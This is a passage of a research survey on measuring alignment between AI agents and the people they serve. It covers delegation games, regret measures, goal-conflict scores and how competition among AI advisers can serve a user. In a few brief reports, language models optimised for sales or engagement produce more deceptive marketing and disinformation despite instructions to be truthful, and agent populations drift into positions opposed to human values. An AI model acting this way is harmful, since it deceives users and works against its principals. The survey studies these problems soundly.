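Sourbut and colleagues checked their results on randomly generated games. They varied one of the four measures from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9. At each value, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. For each game, they averaged the principals' welfare over all the outcomes consistent with the agents' capabilities. Welfare rose with each measure, but it depended more on alignment than on capability, which they attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games.

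They repeated the simulations with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1. The general pattern held, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. In 100,000 further simulations, they varied how the agents weighed the principals' interests. With unequal ratios, the principals could suffer losses even when the agents were perfectly aligned and lost no welfare of their own.

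The researchers specified the agents' capabilities and then selected outcomes to match them, without any agents learning or negotiating. The results therefore show how the measures behave in typical random games, not whether real agents with high scores serve their principals well. Random games are also unlikely to resemble the traveller's dilemma, in which high alignment helps little.

A second set of experiments, on 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes each, tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. An observer can calculate alignment from whatever outcomes are in the sample, whereas measuring capability requires comparing what the agents did with what they could have done, and agents of fixed ability may never produce the alternatives.

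To make progress, Sourbut and colleagues assumed that no payoff is negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. With enough data, collective capability is then at most

$$\frac{\text{lowest welfare observed}}{\text{highest welfare observed}}$$

among outcomes of acting together. This works only if the sample eventually includes every outcome that agents of that capability might produce. If the two cars always take the Autobahn, the ratio is 6/6, or 1, although their collective capability is 0. Consistent failure looks the same as consistent success.

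The ease of estimating alignment also depends on the strong assumption that each observation includes the payoffs of both agents and principals. This is reasonable in a game with known reward functions. For language-model agents, the observer would first have to infer the payoffs from behaviour, which introduces the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Other forms of delegation

Sourbut and colleagues note that their model is limited to one-shot games in which each principal has exactly one agent and only the agents act. The experiments also leave out random policies, because no method could find all the nearly rational ones in a game of useful size.

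Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. *ALIGN* (2026) studies a single principal who gives the same reasoning problem to several language-model agents and ranks their answers. It proves that this can produce better results than using one agent, because each extra answer is another chance of a good one. The proof assumes that the agents are alike and that their payoffs are not negatively correlated with the principal's. If they were, the agents would submit answers that undermine the principal's goal, and collecting more answers would not protect against this.

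Principals also do something in practice, since they at least choose what to tell their agents. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when honesty is their best choice. A user with true preferences $\theta$ makes a report $t$, and the software responds with an action $\pi(t)$. If $U$ is the user's expected payoff, the software's within-range regret is

$$W = \max_t U(\pi(t)) - U(\pi(\theta))$$

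This is the most the user could gain by giving their own software a false report. The ordinary regret, $R$, compares the result of an honest report with the result of the best possible action, even if no report would produce that action.

Dube illustrates this with a program that bids whatever its user says an item is worth. Suppose the item is worth 60 dollars and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the winner pays the rival's bid, 60 is the best bid and $W$ is 0. If the winner pays their own bid, an honest report earns nothing even when it wins. A report of 30 wins 30% of the time and gains 30 dollars when it does, so $W$ is 9 dollars. Across 60,000 random games, $W$ averaged 1.17 and $R$ averaged 1.64, and $W$ was strictly smaller in 58% of them.

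A $W$ of 0 doesn't establish that software is loyal, though Dube uses that word for it. As Dube points out, software that ignores its user and always takes the same action also has a $W$ of 0. The program that bids too much has no goal of its own that conflicts with its user's. Within-range regret shows whether a user could get better results by giving a different description, whatever the reason, so it doesn't separate preferences from competence as individual alignment and individual capability do.

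### When competence makes up for misalignment

People often delegate to someone whose goals differ from theirs because that person knows more, as when they hire a financial adviser who charges fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when it is rational to delegate to an AI system in this way. They distinguish the system's alignment, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options open to it. The person delegating may be uncertain about all three.

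Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person would hand over every possible decision to an agent only if the agent shared every preference she would have between two courses of action after learning what it believes and wants. The proof assumes a rich enough set of possible decisions and an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and goals.

Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less agreement. In one example, a person thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet on it at unknown odds. She can let an agent with the same goals decide. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, but it is badly underconfident, because rain always follows the first estimate and never the second. She never does worse by letting the agent decide, and at even odds she does better. Yet she would disagree with some of its choices. When its estimate is 60%, for example, the agent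 turns down a 90-cent ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains, but she would buy the ticket if she knew that estimate.

Greater accuracy is valuable only if the agent's goals are close enough to the principal's. An agent with exactly opposite preferences does the most harm when it is perfectly accurate, and the principal would be better off if the agent chose at random.

Reach can matter even if the agent has no advantage in accuracy. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, and each will face a randomly chosen box that they may open or leave shut. They know what each box might contain, with every possibility equally likely, and they open a box if the average value of its possible contents isn't negative.

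| Box | Possible contents | Average gain from the best choice | Who may face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Alice or Bob |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Alice or Bob |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | 0 (leave shut) | Alice or Bob |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob only |

Alice expects 0.67 if she acts for herself and 1.9 if Bob acts for her. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she would therefore still delegate if Bob charged a fee, although charging it makes him imperfectly aligned with her. By these averages, she should accept a fee of up to 1.23.

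Their own score for comparing the two options is losses minus gains, and it counts as losses any winnings missed by leaving a box shut. Lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57, a difference of 1.46. This is larger than the difference in expected payoff because of the missed winnings in box 3. A fee of 1.40 would be smaller than the difference in scores but more than Bob's help is worth, so the expected payoff is a safer guide to whether delegation is worthwhile.

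An agent with enough reach could be worth using even if it tried to minimise Alice's payoff, provided its worst option was better for her than her own best option. But reach can also add options far worse than any she has. Sourbut and colleagues' model can't represent either case, because its principals and agents share one fixed set of outcomes.

In an extended version of the paper, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) also consider learning when to delegate by repeatedly trying both options. In their simulations, a standard learning method settled on the better option as long as the rewards didn't vary too much. This approach requires that the principal can tolerate repeated mistakes. For a single high-stakes decision, the principal has to judge the agent's alignment, accuracy and reach beforehand.

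## Measuring alignment in large and mixed populations

When many people and AI systems share an environment, the usual way to get a single alignment score for them all is to average the scores of every pair. This can hide intense conflicts. Suppose 100 neighbours disagree mildly, so that each of their 4,950 pairs has a conflict score of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If five of those pairs start feuding and their scores rise to 1, the average rises only to 0.021.

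An average also hides coalitions, which is why average correlation could not distinguish two opposed teams of five from a free-for-all among ten. A full table of pairs would reveal the teams, but it can still miss the problems that agents face in forming alliances. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied games in which three players divide a prize of 1. In Odd One Out, each player picks one of two actions, say heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two takes the whole prize. If all three pick the same action, they split it. When the third player always picks heads, the other two face this game:

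| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The two could share the whole prize by taking turns picking tails. But tails is never worse for either of them than heads, and if both pick it, the stubborn third player wins everything. Agents that learned independently tended towards this result.

Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma and found it in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated games of the same type. The players in these games are interchangeable and their total payoff is fixed, so every pair's payoffs have a correlation of −0.5, the lowest average possible for three players. The correlations are therefore the same whether or not a game contains the dilemma.

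### The probability that two goals conflict

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a measure for populations that may include both people and AI systems. They divide life into "problem areas", such as grocery shopping or avoiding collisions, and assume that each agent has at most one goal in each area. Misalignment in an area is the probability that two agents drawn at random have conflicting goals there, weighted by how much they care:

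$$\text{Mis}_p = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b} c(g_a,g_b)\,\sqrt{w_a w_b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, and $c(g_a,g_b)$ is the probability that the goals of agents $a$ and $b$ are incompatible. The weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ run from 0 to 1 and represent how important the area is to each agent. The overall score is the average over all areas.

Suppose 100 agents care fully about an area and split evenly between two mutually exclusive goals. Then 50 × 50 = 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs conflict, for a score of 0.505. If 90 agents have one goal and 10 have the other, only 900 pairs conflict, and the score is 0.18.

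With $k$ equally common goals, all mutually exclusive, the score is

$$\frac{n(k-1)}{k(n-1)}$$

In a large population, about $1/k$ of the other agents share any given agent's goal, so the score approaches $(k-1)/k$, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.9 for ten. Kierans and colleagues call this limit an upper bound, but smaller populations exceed it, and two agents with opposite goals score 1. It would be an upper bound if the same agent could be drawn twice, as in *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (2017), an earlier model of how contentious a topic is within a group. That model divides by $(k-1)/k$, so the deepest possible split scores 1 for any number of opinions. Without this step, a score of 0.5 in a large population means the deepest possible split over two goals but a fairly mild one over ten.

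The simulations in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* mostly confirm what the formulas imply. When agents received goals at random, scores varied widely in small populations and settled as the populations grew. Scores were highest when all goals were equally common. The number of areas didn't affect where scores settled, and neither did how conflict was spread across them, if the average stayed the same. One area of total conflict and three of perfect harmony therefore score the same as four areas that each have a conflict level of 0.25.

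### Shoppers, cars and pedestrians

In the first of two case studies, the agents are a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. Their misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, where the system saves the customer time by suggesting familiar items. It is 0.42 for household goods, where the system recommends clearance items late at night to the customer, who is trying not to buy on impulse. The average is 0.26, but the separate scores are more useful because the customer can see from them where to be careful.

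The second case study concerns a self-driving car that unexpectedly meets a pedestrian in CARLA, a driving simulator. The study covers eight problem areas, including collisions with pedestrians, red lights and appropriate speed. Avoiding a collision with a pedestrian has a weight of 0.99 for the pedestrian and 0.50 for the car. In the other seven areas, the pedestrian's weights are 0.15 or less. Even if the car and pedestrian conflict completely in every area, their misalignment is 0.70 for pedestrian collisions but only 0.21 on average. Kierans and colleagues simulated 1,000 cars and pedestrians and found low misalignment scores for almost every mix of the two. They attributed this to the many areas with low weights.

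Adding eight more areas that neither party cares about would halve the average to 0.11. This is a serious problem for one suggested use of the scores, letting policymakers require new AI models to reach certain levels of alignment. A developer could improve a model's score by adding areas in which nobody disagrees.

The score also depends heavily on conflict probabilities that someone has to set by hand. In all eight areas, the car and the pedestrian share the goal of avoiding a given event, and under the model's rules identical goals never conflict. The researchers assume some conflict anyway, because the two may want to avoid the event in different ways. That is reasonable, but the score could then be anything from 0 to 0.21, and the model includes no method for choosing the probabilities.

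Indifference also lowers the misalignment score. If the car gave no weight to hitting pedestrians, misalignment over collisions would fall from 0.70 to 0 and the average from 0.21 to 0.12, even though a car that doesn't care whether it hits people is more dangerous to them than one that does.

Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out power relations, changes over time and goals that support each other. Leaving out power matters most when AI agents greatly outnumber people. If one person's goal conflicts with the shared goal of 50 AI agents, 50 of the 1,275 pairs conflict, and the score is 0.04. The score would be the same if one AI agent disagreed with the person and the other 49 agents, even though the person would then be in the majority.

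A population consisting only of AI agents can even have a misalignment score of 0 after all of them have adopted a harmful position. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents that behave well when tested alone can collectively adopt positions opposed to human values. In one experiment, adding 35 stubborn agents to a population of 50 changed the collective opinion, and removing them later did not change it back. If such a population moves from one unanimous position to another, the score rises during the change and then returns to 0. Including people in the population would reveal the problem, but only in proportion to their numbers.

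### How competing AI systems can serve a user

Conflict among AI systems can benefit their users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who gets advice from several AI systems whose preferences all differ slightly from the user's. For example, a doctor might consult several medical AI systems that each give weight to patients' welfare but also favour their sponsor's drugs. If every drug company sponsors such a system, the biases can cancel out, so that the average of the systems' preferences matches the doctor's.

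Write $u(a,y)$ for the user's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, from taking action $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ for the utility of AI system $i$. The misalignment score $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that remains after choosing the best constant $c$ and non-negative weights $w_i$:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{w\ge 0,\;c}\;\max_{a,y}\;\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big|$$

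The score is 0 if some mix of the systems' utilities matches the user's exactly, even if no single system comes close.

Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge and two lawyers, in which the lawyers play the part of the AI systems. Both lawyers know whether the defendant is guilty, but the judge knows only that the probability is 2/3. (The payoffs here go up to 2, which doesn't affect the argument.)

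| Verdict | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convict an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's payoff is always the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so $\varepsilon$ is 0. A judge who learned the truth would get 2. If the prosecutor is the only source of information, their best plan is to reveal nothing, because the judge will then always convict and get an average of 5/3. If the defence lawyer is the only source, their best plan is to describe all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge can then do no better than acquit everyone described as innocent, and again gets an average of 5/3.

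Neither plan is an equilibrium. If nobody reveals anything, the defence lawyer gets 0, but would get 2/3 by revealing the truth. If the defence lawyer uses the half-truth, the prosecutor gets 2/3, but would get 4/3 by revealing the truth. Whenever the judge gets less than 2 on average, the lawyers' combined payoff is also below 2 on average. Revealing the truth would raise their total to 2, so at least one of them would gain from revealing it. The judge therefore gets 2 on average in every equilibrium.

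The same argument works for any number of AI systems and for an inexact mix. If $u^*$ is what the user could expect from a perfectly aligned AI system, then in every Nash equilibrium the user's expected utility is at least

$$u^* - 2\varepsilon$$

The result depends on both the mix and the competition between the lawyers. If each lawyer follows the plan that would be best if they were the judge's only source, the judge still gets just 5/3 after hearing both.

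A user with access to only one misaligned AI system may gain nothing from it. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) describes a game in which the system sees a string of ones and zeros and the user tries to guess each digit. The system wants the user to guess "one" as often as possible. If the digits are independent, the user does no better with the system's optimal advice than without it. If they are related, the user can gain, but the number of correct guesses never rises by more than half. The largest gain in the paper's examples is 26%.

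### What the guarantee assumes

The simplest version of the guarantee applies when the user tries all the systems and then uses only the best one. If the user consults all of them on every decision, the guarantee needs a further condition, for example that a single aligned system could always lead the user to the best action. Collina and colleagues also prove a version for a less calculating user, who reports beliefs honestly and sometimes picks a slightly inferior action. This version is of little practical use because, with two possible actions and a 1% chance of failure, its formulas require about 4 × 10¹⁶ rounds of conversation to guarantee an error below 0.05 in the user's estimates.

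In the two versions with a fully rational user, the user knows how each system behaves and draws the right conclusions from its output. The developers also have to reach an equilibrium, which can be computationally hard even in simpler settings. Each developer has to care about what the user finally does, whether or not the user chose its system.

Developers who compete for attention or sales have a different incentive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even when the models were instructed to be truthful. The theorem assumes a user who can tell what each system's advice is worth, so these results don't contradict it, but they suggest that competition may do harm when the audience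 can't tell.

The guarantee also covers only one user, or many with the same preferences. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different preferences, provided that each developer can offer every user a different version of its system. If everyone has to use the same version, the guarantee can fail completely. In the paper's example, two developers serve two users. Each developer would like one user to be well informed, but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Because both users see whatever a system reveals, neither developer reveals anything.

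### Testing the mix

Collina and colleagues tested how well mixtures fit in practice by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios while playing an ordinary person, then judge them again under 100 reworded versions of the instructions. The best weighted mix of the reworded versions had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single version. When the target was people's average ratings of films, the reduction was about 75%. Equal weights did much worse than the best mix, and for films they did worse than the best single version. The best mixes gave weight to only about 18 versions for ethics and 26 for films.

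The ethics result is weak evidence about people, because the same language model supplied both the target and the mix. A third test compared real people's answers to opinion polls with those of nine language models. Here too, the best mix of models came closer to individual people's opinions than the best single model did. In the follow-up paper's tests on similar data, adding models improved the fit, but some groups remained harder to match. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest.

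All these tests measure average error, but the theorem depends on the largest error. A low average is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the guarantee to be useful.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to six AI systems. The user's utility never fell below the guaranteed minimum and was usually above it. Lower values of $\varepsilon$ strongly predicted better results for the user, and in most cases adding just a second system improved the results greatly.

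More systems also help if every developer aims for the user's preferences and misses at random. With 100 combinations of action and state, 415 such systems are enough to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.1 with 95% probability. The user could still lose 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result also requires the systems' errors to be independent, which is doubtful for systems trained on much the same data. If every system overrates the same bad option, adding more won't correct the mistake.

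### Why diversity raises one score and lowers the other

The courtroom example shows how the two measures can give different results. Suppose that everyone cares fully about the verdict and that, on Kierans and colleagues' scale, each lawyer has a conflict level of 0.5 with the judge and 1 with the other lawyer.

| People in court | Goal-conflict score | Judge's $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and prosecutor | 0.50 | 0.5 |
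| Judge and two prosecutors | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer | 0.67 | 0 |

With only a prosecutor, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 because the prosecutor gets 0 from any acquittal, while the judge's payoff depends on whether the defendant was innocent. A second prosecutor lowers the goal-conflict score, since the two prosecutors agree, but does not help the judge. A defence lawyer raises the goal-conflict score and lets the judge learn the truth.

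The goal-conflict score counts disagreements among everyone present, while $\varepsilon$ concerns what one party can obtain from the others. Adding an AI system can never raise $\varepsilon$, because the best mix can give the new system a weight of 0. So $\varepsilon$ does not measure harm that the new system does to the other systems or to bystanders. Sourbut and colleagues' collective alignment compares every agent's preferences with the welfare of the whole group.
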